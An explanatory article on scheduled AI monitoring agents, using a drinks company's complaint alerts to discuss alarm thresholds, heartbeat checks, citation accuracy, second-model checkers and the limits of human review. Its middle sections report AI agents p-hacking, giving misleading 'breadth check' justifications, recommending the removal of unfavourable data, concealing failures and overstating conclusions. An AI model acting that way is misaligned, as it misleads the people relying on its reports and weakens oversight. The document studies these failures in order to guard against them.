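| 0.005% test on each cluster | 1 | 39% on the first day | 28% |
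| 1% test passed on two days running | 2 | 81% on the second day | 29% |

Confirmation catches far more crises than the strict threshold, but never on the first day. That delay could matter a great deal for illness but hardly matters for an aftertaste, so the company might reasonably use different rules for the two. The second test also needs new posts. An hourly check of the past 24 hours shares 23 of those hours with the previous check, so passing twice in a row proves very little. Confirmation removes only chance errors, so if a single group of accounts keeps posting invented complaints, the cluster will pass on both days.

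*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) uses a related idea for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. If a result must be significant at several looks, the threshold at each look can be looser. In the drinks company's case, requiring significance in two tests at about 0.7% each would produce as few false alarms as one test at 0.005%.

An error budget sets the total risk of a false alarm in advance and divides it among the tests. Clinical trials do this with alpha spending, which lets investigators choose when to test. Unlike a trial, a scheduled agent may run for years with no set end. One way to make a 5% budget last forever is to use the fraction $1/(k(k+1))$ of it in week $k$, since these fractions add up to 1. The threshold is then 2.5% in the first week, but it falls to 0.045% by the tenth and 0.0018% by the fifty-second, when the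 agent will miss all but the largest changes. A company may prefer to renew the budget, for example by accepting one false warning a quarter.

Always-valid tests keep their error rate however often someone checks the results. One kind works like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the assumption were true. The software starts with a stake of 1 and raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. Such a test usually needs more data than one planned for a single check. Months without change tend to shrink the stake to almost nothing, so a real change takes longer to detect. The company can restart the test every month, but each restart adds a new false-alarm risk of up to 5%.

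Controlling the false discovery rate limits the average share of false findings among those reported. This suits a list of many items, such as the themes in a Monday report, where a reader can accept one mistake in ten. It is less helpful for rare crises, because the usual method averages over days and counts a day without alarms as error-free. With a limit of 10%, the agent could still raise false alarms on about ten of every hundred quiet days, while the one real crisis would add, on average, fewer than one real alarm.

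### 200 mentions or 20,000

Pulsar promises that Saga catches a cluster "at 200 mentions, not 20,000", but this describes only the clusters that grow. To judge the promise, a client would need to know how many clusters reach 200 mentions and then stop growing, and Pulsar's launch post doesn't give that figure.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of clusters reaching a given size halves each time the size doubles, and that a growing cluster doubles every six hours. Only one in 100 clusters that reach 200 mentions will then grow into a big story of 20,000, which will take about 40 hours. A threshold of 200 therefore gives the communications team about 40 hours' notice of each big story, along with 99 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 800 cuts the number of warnings to a quarter and still gives about 28 hours' notice. The higher threshold is better unless the team needs the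 extra 12 hours.

Some of those 99 warnings would be useful. If 240 people say that a drink made them ill, the company should know, even if the number never reaches 300. The number of mentions is a better guide to publicity than to harm, so a sensible brief sets a low threshold for reports of illness and a much higher one for jokes about the label.

The client sets the threshold, but it is hard to choose well without a record of past clusters, and Pulsar is the one with fifteen years of data. Before switching the warnings on, the head of communications could ask the vendor to run her brief on last year's posts and list every warning it would have produced. She would see how many were about unimportant things and whether the agent would have caught the crises she remembers.

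### Analysts that search for a finding

These corrections need a count of the tests, or at least a fixed plan for them. A language model that reads a week's posts, tries several comparisons and writes up the most striking one provides neither. The drinks company's brief makes this more likely because it requires a report every Monday, even if nothing has happened. Statisticians use the term p-hacking for trying many analyses and presenting the best result as though it were the only one. The "p" refers to the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one found.

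In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested how often AI agents do this without being told to. They simulated 2,000-participant trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants to include and the exact method. An analysis fixed in advance would have given a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

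The analyses themselves were mostly sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's analyses on new data that contained no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. The error came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results, which is why checking it on fresh data works so well. A scheduled agent has an advantage in getting fresh data because new posts arrive every day.

For cases without fresh data, Gunsilius and colleagues developed a correction that reruns the agent many times on random portions of the original data. It compares how often the agent picks the same analysis when the result looks good ($a_1$) and when it doesn't ($a_0$). If the reported p-value is $u$, the corrected one is

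$$\hat p = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

On data from a well-known study of minimum wages in fast-food restaurants, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable reruns and 7.2% of the others, and correcting for this difference raises the p-value to 0.043. In the simulated trials, 640 reruns per analysis reduced the false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. But with 240 reruns, the method detected a real 6.2-point rise in employment 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. Hundreds of reruns are too many for every Monday report, but they might be worth paying for before the company withdraws a drink.

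The agents' own assurances are unreliable. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna wrote in its log that it was testing more outcomes only as a "breadth check", then chose the outcome with the clearest result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the strongest of about 30 results from the minimum-wage data, and the reruns showed no sign of selection. But the model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

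The wording of a request also affects whether an agent will p-hack. Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on data from four published studies that had found no effect. According to the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying p-hacking, both agents refused an open request for significant results and called it misconduct, but complied when the researchers presented the same task as a legitimate exercise. An agent that breaks complaints down by country, age and platform routinely analyses subgroups separately. In the package's own simulations, doing so raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 21%.

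Telling an agent what to believe now seems less likely to bias its analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing views on questions such as immigration and coffee, and the agents drew opposing conclusions from the same data. AI reviewers found no major error in 86% of the analyses, so checking each analysis separately would not have exposed the bias. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the effect had disappeared. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) likewise found, in 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex, that an anti-immigration prompt didn't shift the agents' average estimates. According to that paper, the remaining weakness is in the step from an estimate to a verdict. In a Monday report, the phrase "a serious decline"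 therefore deserves more suspicion than the figure of 65.

These are mostly laboratory results, but Meta has seen the problem in ordinary use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps the company's staff analyse A/B tests, either in conversation or unattended on a schedule. Fixed code calculates every number in its reports, which prevents arithmetic mistakes but not p-hacking, because the model still chooses which calculations to run. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing data from unfavourable days. Meta now audits finished sessions for this kind of advice and for searches across measures or time periods. It lets the agent search freely when tracing a fault, but wants decisions to launch a product to rest on measures and a duration fixed beforehand.

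The drinks company could write the same distinction into its brief. The agent would use the fixed score for any claim that a country's reputation has changed, and would list new themes separately as leads to test on the following week's posts. The brief should also let the agent write "nothing notable this week".

### What silence means

On most days the agent sends no warning, and the head of communications assumes that all is well. But she would also get no warning if the Polish data feed had broken or the threshold were too high. Even when the agent is working, she may learn little from a day without a warning. The strict rule of 0.005% per cluster catches 39% of crises on the first day, so a day without a warning lowers the chance that a crisis has begun from 1% to only 0.6%.

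A heartbeat message, which the software sends after every run even when there is nothing to report, distinguishes some of these cases. A message that says only "run completed" shows that the program started and finished, but nothing more. A more useful heartbeat gives the number of posts collected in each country beside the usual number, the time of the latest post, and how close the largest cluster came to the threshold. If it shows 9,000 posts from Germany and none from Poland, the Polish feed has failed. Partial failures are harder to spot. If the feed lost half its posts, the software would count only 120 of the 240 complaints about the elderflower drink and send no warning. Comparing the volume with a normal Thursday's would reveal the loss, but public holidays would then cause false alarms about the feed.

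People rarely notice that an email hasn't come, so a separate program should watch for the heartbeat and alert someone when it is late. The program should run outside the agent's system, or one failure could stop both.

Meta's agent checks which days' data have arrived before it requests any results, and its software blocks a scheduled report if a section is empty. Such checks shouldn't depend on the model's judgement. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes tasks in which the data or code was missing and the agent was supposed to say so. With neutral instructions, Claude Code did this in 100% of cases and Codex in 90%. When the instructions pressed for confirmation of a finding, the rates fell to 70% and 60%. Daley and colleagues also describe a failure that an empty-section check would miss. Their agent loads written procedures as it needs them, and if it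 never loads one, it skips that step without an error message.

When a heartbeat shows normal figures, the company still can't tell whether the day was quiet or the threshold was too high. It can find out with planted test events. The vendor adds invented complaints to the agent's incoming data, without posting anything in public, and the company sees whether a warning arrives. A batch of 240 complaints about the elderflower drink tests whether the whole chain works, from collection to inbox. To test the threshold, the company has to plant an event that it would want to know about even if the brief doesn't call for a warning. Suppose the vendor plants complaints from 150 people in Spain about glass in a minor drink that normally draws three complaints a day. That is fifty times the average but below the minimum of 200, so the agent sends no warning and the company learns that its rule is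 wrong.

During a test, the recipients must be able to tell that the warning isn't real before anybody phones a retailer. The vendor must delete the invented complaints afterwards, or they will raise the four-week average and make the next real warning less likely. Even if the agent catches all of 20 planted events, it could still be missing up to 14% of such events, at 95% confidence. The invented complaints will also resemble crises someone at the company has already imagined. If Polish customers use a nickname for the drink that is missing from the agent's query, and the person who writes the test complaints doesn't know it either, the agent will pass every test and still miss the real posts.

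## How reliable the finished reports are

Suppose every data feed works, the threshold is sensible, and the Monday report arrives at seven with a summary, four charts and a link behind each claim. It is finished in the sense that it looks ready to use, and the head of communications could forward it to the board unchanged. That is what she pays for, but a report without good evidence behind it would look just as finished.

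A finished report hides how the agent produced it. The agent may have searched three times for Spanish sales figures, found none and written about online mentions instead. It may have taken a story about a rival's product recall from a blog that had copied it from another blog. It may have divided June's complaints by May's sales because June's sales figures weren't out yet. A junior analyst would probably mention any of this when handing over the report, but an agent may not unless its brief tells it to.

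*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a test with 928 financial research tasks, starts from the view that an answer can guide a decision only if another analyst can audit it. That analyst needs to know which source and period the agent used, how it defined its terms, what it assumed and how it did the calculation. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took fluent prose, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. It also cites work in which agents concealed their own failures in the reports they wrote.

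### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example in a Monday report | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A link to a Polish consumer survey that doesn't exist | Open the link |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | "Poland will raise its sugar tax in spring", with a link to an article about a proposal | Read the source |
| Stale fact | A rival's market share from 2024, in the present tense | Look for a newer source |
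| Wrong calculation | "Complaints are up 800%", when they went from 30 to 240, a rise of 700% | Redo the calculation |
| Omission | Three articles that blame a drink for illness, without the laboratory test that cleared it | Search for what is missing |

Early chatbots were notorious for inventing sources. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Agents that search the web now mostly cite pages that exist, but invented sources still appear. A report that Deloitte sold to the Australian government in 2025 contained several. A dead link doesn't prove that a source was invented, because a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 have since gone offline. Looking up the address in a web archive helps to distinguish a page that has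 disappeared from one that never existed.

Real sources that don't support the claim are now much more common. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on unsolved biomedical questions, audits 4,649 citations of real papers made by three models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5.1 also judged the citations by comparing each claim with the cited paper's title and abstract. It rated 37.4% of the papers as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. Some of the missing support may be in the papers but outside the titles and abstracts.

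The way models write citations may be part of the explanation. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model can therefore write a sentence from memory and then add a link that fits the topic.

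Stale facts and omissions are harder to find because they can pass a citation check. The link works, and the page contains exactly what the agent wrote.

### Agents against professional analysts

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase, is one of the more detailed comparisons of agents' reports with human work. The researchers collected 100 reports in which professional analysts at two firms assessed 25 large American companies ahead of their quarterly results. They then had four research agents write about the same companies, with the same structure and closely matched dates. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the agents ran on 2025 models that are well behind today's: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning.

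Reports from one of the two firms averaged 2.84 for quality on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), while the best agent, Gemini, averaged 2.31. The analysts wrote more coherent reports and explained causes in more depth, but Gemini was slightly better at stating and justifying its assumptions.

To check factuality, one language model split each report into claims, and another compared each claim with the source the agent had cited for it.

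| Agent | Quality (1–4) | Claims the source supports | Claims missing from the source | Claims with a source too vague or inaccessible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 2.31 | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 2.02 | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

Gemini wrote the best reports but came third for factuality, so a client who chose an agent by reading sample reports would not have chosen the most accurate one. About four-fifths of the claims contained numbers. All four agents did worse on these than on purely descriptive claims, so a precise figure is no reason to check a claim less carefully.

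If 86% of claims hold, a report with 40 claims has five or six that don't (40 × 0.14 = 5.6). Between four and five of those are missing from the cited source, and about one has a link that nobody can check. Some may still be true. If errors fall independently, the chance that all 40 claims hold is $0.86^{40}$, or about 1 in 400. For an even chance, the rate would have to be 98.3%. A reader can't tell from the rate which claims fail, and it applies equally to a footnote, where a mistake may harm nobody, and to the sentence that the Polish manager reads out to a retailer.

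Over six months, share prices moved the way the OpenAI agent's recommendations implied in 76.9% of cases, against 53.3% for the firm's analysts. But the agents wrote their reports in retrospect, sometimes after the companies had published their results, with only an instruction in the prompt to ignore later information. Haque and colleagues checked the dates of the sources that the agents cited, but this check would miss any later page that an agent read and didn't cite. The comparison of forecasts therefore deserves less weight than the factuality rates.

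### Newer models

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, sets agents questions about public company filings, pitched at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. Some facts in each answer are dealbreakers, and an agent that gets one wrong receives no credit for the question. Gemini 4 Argon led the final standings of this test, *Finance Agent v2*, dated 29 October 2026, with 65.4%. The best models get every detail right in only about half of their answers. Still, progress has been fast, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, scored 43.0% on the same test.

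These scores aren't comparable with the 86% above, because one bad claim can make a whole answer fail. They are more useful for showing where agents go wrong. The best score was 84.8% for analysing earnings announcements but 34.5% for building financial models. Agents are now fairly reliable at finding and summarising figures, but not at choosing a method and carrying it through many steps, even with a calculator.

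Vals AI's *Vals Index* lists scores for later models on a revised version of the test. On 25 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.5%, Gemini 4 Neon 68.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra 60.7%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 67.7% on the revised version, so the gain since October is smaller than it appears. A good score in one field is also a poor guide to performance in another. On corporate tax questions that require cited legal authority, Gemini 4 Neon scored 54.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 32.1%.

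A scheduled agent has to get the same job right every week. Artificial Analysis' *Introducing AA-AnalystAgent* describes a test of analysis on spreadsheets and documents in which each model attempts every task five times. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got 54% of tasks right on all five attempts, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make these models, have since released newer ones. If all the tasks were equally hard, 54% on five attempts would mean about 88% on a single one. A client who tries such an agent once will probably be impressed, but at that rate about 12% of its weekly reports would be wrong.

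### Citations that work and conclusions that don't

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 leading models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the page supported the claim in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5.

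When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They suspect that models mix up their sources when there are too many. The drinks company's agent would be at risk because each run needs many searches to cover twelve drinks and three rivals in four countries.

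However, the method applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and it counts uncertain cases as failures. A model that writes long passages with one link at the end will therefore look worse than it is. The models are also several versions old, so the same collapse may not happen with GPT-6.2 Astra.

A report can also mislead when every citation is sound. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies "smoothing", its term for conclusions that are firmer or broader than the evidence behind them. For example, "Polish customers are turning against the elderflower drink" is smoothed if the sources show only that some customers in Kraków complained and that sales in Gdańsk went up.

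To measure smoothing, one model extracts a report's main conclusions. A second searches the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and a third searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then compares each conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 means that the agent has smoothed the evidence enough to matter. On the largest of the four sets of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. Severe smoothing (a score of 4 or more) was rare for the first two but affected 35% of Gemini's conclusions.

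Singha Roy and colleagues found that engaging with full documents can help, but agents' failure to read their sources can't be the whole explanation for smoothing. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, yet it smoothed about as little as Sol and much less than most of the others. These scores probably understate omission, because the method covers only documents that the report cites and misses any inconvenient article that the agent found and left out.

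### Errors that outlive a run

Unlike an agent writing a one-off report, a scheduled agent may use its own earlier reports as evidence and repeat their errors. Suppose that in the first week of March the agent misreads a trade article and writes that a Polish supermarket chain has dropped the elderflower drink, when the chain has only moved it to another shelf. In the second week, the agent loads the stored report as background and cites it when writing that the drink "remains" unavailable at the chain. By the third week it has two reports that agree, and it attributes a fall in Poland's score to the loss of the chain.

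The claim would now pass a citation check, because the earlier report exists, is on the right topic and contains exactly that statement. Three weeks of matching reports also look like confirmation to the reader.

The problem grows when an agent maintains a single document, as Elicit's Routines do. Suppose the document gains ten claims a week and 14% of them are bad. Without any rechecking, it will contain about 73 bad claims after a year. If the agent rechecks the whole document every week and removes half of the bad claims, their number levels off at about three. That is optimistic, since a model that misread an article once may well misread it again.

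Fresh retrieval means that the agent goes back to the original sources in each run. It uses its old reports only to see what it has already told the client, not as evidence. This costs more, and an old mistake can still come back. If the company mentions the lost supermarket in a newsletter and a trade website repeats it, the next search will return the agent's mistake from what looks like an independent source.

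An easier protection is to date each claim. The software stores the claim with its original source, the source's date and the date of the last check. By June, a claim such as "Chain has dropped the drink (trade article, 2 March, last checked 2 March)" may be out of date, and the software can keep it out of new reports until the agent has checked it again. The permitted age should vary with the type of claim, since a rival's share price can be out of date within a day, while its founding year stays the same. Dates work well against outdated facts but don't prevent claims that were wrong from the start, although the stored record does identify the article someone needs to read to check them.

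### A second model as checker

Some vendors have another model check a report before delivery. SiliconANGLE's *Brightwave’s new platform orchestrates autonomous agents to create extensive research reports* (2025) describes a product whose agents include fact-checkers. When the agents determine that the work is finished, a separate language model checks whether the result fulfils the user's request.

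The errors a checker can catch depend on the material it can use. If it reads only the report, it can catch contradictions and implausible numbers. It has to open the cited pages to find invented sources and unsupported claims, and it needs the underlying data to redo a calculation. Finding stale facts and omissions requires a new search for evidence against the report, which can take nearly as much work as the original research.

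AI checkers vary a lot in quality. Before Haque and colleagues chose a model to grade their reports, they compared the candidates' grades on a sample with those of eight experts. GPT-5 matched the experts on 80% of comparisons between pairs of reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 31%. Those models are old now, but a client should still ask the vendor how often its checker agrees with experts.

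Automated checks can also raise false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an audit of references in survey papers about AI. All 939 citations that the first version flagged as fabricated were false alarms, largely because the software misread PDF files. A second audit, which included manual checks, found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references. Nine of those combined parts of real references, and an automatic comparison of authors caught only two of the nine.

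The most serious weakness is that the checker may share the writer's errors. Models learn from much the same text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions, and two models may misread an ambiguous article in the same way. They may also favour their own work. In the *OpenBioRQ* audit, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same citations. GLM rejected more of Qwen's citations than Opus did (20.2% against 13.0%) and more of DeepSeek's (13.1% against 7.6%), but fewer of its own (56.7% against 64.9%). GLM had only 97 citations in the audit, so this may be chance, but it is what one would expect if models tend to accept their own mistakes.

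Checking a report with a second model helps much less when the two models share errors. Suppose the second model catches 80% of the bad claims in the 40-claim report. About 1.1 of the original 5.6 will get through. If it instead shares half of the writer's errors, approves all of those and catches 80% of the rest, about 3.4 will get through. Adding a third model that shares the same errors lowers this only to 2.9.

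It helps if the model that checks a report comes from a different company than the model that wrote it. Vals AI, for example, has three models grade its finance test, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It helps more if the checker has something the writer didn't, such as the full text of the sources or a program that recalculates the figures. Outsiders can also plant material in public sources to sway an agent that reads them, and a checker that relies on the same pages may be swayed too.

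A judge like Brightwave's compares the result with the request, which for a scheduled agent is the brief. If the brief still lists an iced tea brand that the company sold off in June, a careful, well-sourced report on Spanish complaints about that tea would pass.

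## What human review can and cannot catch

Any employee who remembers the sale of the iced tea would spot that mistake without opening a source, but would probably miss a misquoted trade article, because nothing about it looks odd. Which errors a reviewer catches depends on what she already knows and how much of the report she has time to check against its sources.

### Reading, verifying and approving

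People use the word "review" for three activities. Reading the report through takes perhaps ten minutes and catches contradictions, absurd numbers and anything that conflicts with what the reader knows. Verifying means checking a claim against its source. It catches misquoted and invented sources, but it takes minutes for every claim. Approving means deciding that other people may use the report and taking responsibility for that decision. An approver's signature does not show whether she verified every claim or only glanced at the summary.

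The drinks company also has to choose when to review. If someone checks the Monday report before delivery, the errors she finds reach nobody else, but all five recipients have to wait for her. Each recipient can instead check a claim just before using it. This is much less work, since the Polish manager has to verify only the claim she is about to repeat to a retailer, but all five have to remember to do it, often in a hurry. The company can also check a random sample of claims from reports already delivered. This is too late to keep errors from the readers, but the company learns how often the agent is wrong and can decide how much checking later reports need.

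### Twenty-four hours a week

Suppose the company comes to like the Monday report and replaces it with three reports a week for each country, on its own reputation, its rivals and the supermarkets that stock its drinks. That makes 12 reports. If each contains 40 claims and verifying a claim takes 3 minutes, checking everything takes

$$12 \times 40 \times 3 = 1440 \text{ minutes} = 24 \text{ hours}$$

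a week, or three working days. The company bought the agent because nobody had time to read the posts, so it is unlikely to have three days to spare for checking what the agent writes about them. Those 24 hours don't even include looking for omissions.

Sampling is much cheaper. If a share $p$ of claims is wrong, the chance that $n$ claims picked at random include at least one wrong one is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 5%, which is better than any of the four agents managed in the JPMorgan Chase comparison, the results are:

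| Claims checked | Time | Chance of finding an error if 5% are wrong | Highest plausible error rate if the sample is clean (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 42 minutes | 51% | 19% |
| 45 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 90% | 6.4% |
| 90 | 4 hours 30 minutes | 99% | 3.3% |

If a reviewer checks 14 claims and finds them all correct, the error rate could still be nearly one in five. But checking 14 claims a week adds up to 182 in a quarter, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about three percentage points.

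Checking a random sample of claims helps estimate the error rate but removes few errors. If 5% of claims are wrong, the week's 480 claims include 24 errors, and a sample of 45 will catch about two. Random sampling is also as likely to pick a footnote as the sentence that makes someone withdraw a drink. A sensible compromise is to verify the five claims in each report that people are most likely to act on, which takes three hours a week, and to add 14 random ones to track the error rate.

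### When output outgrows the reviewers

Programmers have already run into this problem. They normally submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they take effect. AI has greatly increased the number of pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI.

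The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

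Reviewers weren't especially careless with AI's work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written with AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance. Volume seems to be the main reason review declined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis of open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, supports this explanation. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For contributors it calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

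The loss of human review did no visible damage at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and quick follow-up fixes were no more common after AI-written changes. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught little, or automated review made up for them. But these coarse measures miss defects that take months to surface. The drinks company has even less evidence, because a false sentence about a Polish supermarket doesn't cause a crash that would reveal the error. Unless the company checks a sample of claims, it will have no measure of quality.

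Some software companies have concluded that people should stop reviewing code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, quotes the company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The survey itself links the rising review load to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It recommends that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and track the code that people no longer look at. That advice would also work for reports.

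A shortage of reviewers can also leave the checking to the recipients. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to find security flaws in important software. By October, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, and people had checked about 6,000. At that rate, checking the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to people who maintain open-source programs and had asked to receive everything in bulk.

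In early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The security company VulnCheck reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the total number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000 since September and the number of fixes by 15. These figures probably make the project look less useful than it is. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026).

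The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got 45 of the reports. He went through 34 with his tools and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real. One project's reports may not be typical, but the contrast is a good reason for a client to measure an agent's error rate on the reports it receives before relying on the vendor's figure.

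### How people treat drafts they did not ask for

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may accept a wrong report because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

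When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. They all had the image in front of them and were trained to read it. The drinks company's managers will likewise see a run of good reports before a bad one, and most of them will know less about media analysis than the radiologists knew about mammograms. But the AI system was simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. The radiologists also got only a rating, with no sources to check.

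Review can work far better than this. *For the record*, a survey of research on software that writes medical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that the reviewer can usually compare the note with a recording or her own memory of the visit. The head of communications has no such record of what people in four countries posted last week. Even in medical notes, omissions remained hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a single draft note about a patient they knew something about.

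Doctors also receive unrequested AI drafts of replies to patients' messages in their inboxes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts from 2023 to 2025. In real clinics, doctors seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. The drafts were generally longer than the doctors' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many doctors felt less burdened. In research at New York University, a draft saved about 20 seconds per reply, but TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* warns that reviewing and editing might use up that gain. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary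 Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

These doctors do not seem to accept whatever a machine gives them. But they could write the reply themselves in a minute or two, so they lost little by rejecting a draft, whereas rejecting the Monday report would leave the drinks company with no report. Frequent editing is also weak evidence of careful checking. The head of communications could make every sentence of the draft statement about the elderflower drink warmer and shorter without asking whether the 240 complaints came from 240 people.

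### Does overseeing agents erode the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems get worse with time, because overseeing an agent weakens the abilities people need to do it. The evidence is stronger for some of the argument's five premises than for others.

It starts from the claim that people have to watch agents while they work, because an agent's mistakes can be harmful or impossible to undo, tests can't cover every sequence of steps, and checking the final output misses many errors. This argument is most convincing for agents that delete files or move money. A report can do no harm until somebody believes it, so the drinks company has time to check it afterwards. But checking only the finished report can still miss errors, because it doesn't show which searches failed.

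The next premise is that current agents need more attention than people can give. The user has to do her own job while following a long, fast record of the agent's steps and approving some of them as they come up. Mitchell and colleagues cite vendors and programmers who describe "approval fatigue", where users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also point to anchoring, the tendency of people to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. This premise has good support, and the approvals without comment in He and colleagues' data are what we would expect if it is true.

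They then argue that skills decline when people stop using them. They cite studies of lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance among users of automated systems, and early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Some of this evidence is self-reported, and much of it concerns people who hand a task to AI, so it may not apply to people who supervise an agent and still do other work all day.

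A fourth premise comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The more reliable an automated system is, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. She also loses touch with the situation. At the drinks company, the Polish manager used to read some Polish posts herself and had a sense of what people normally complained about. After a year of the agent's Monday reports, she may have lost that sense, and with it her best chance of noticing that a report is wrong.

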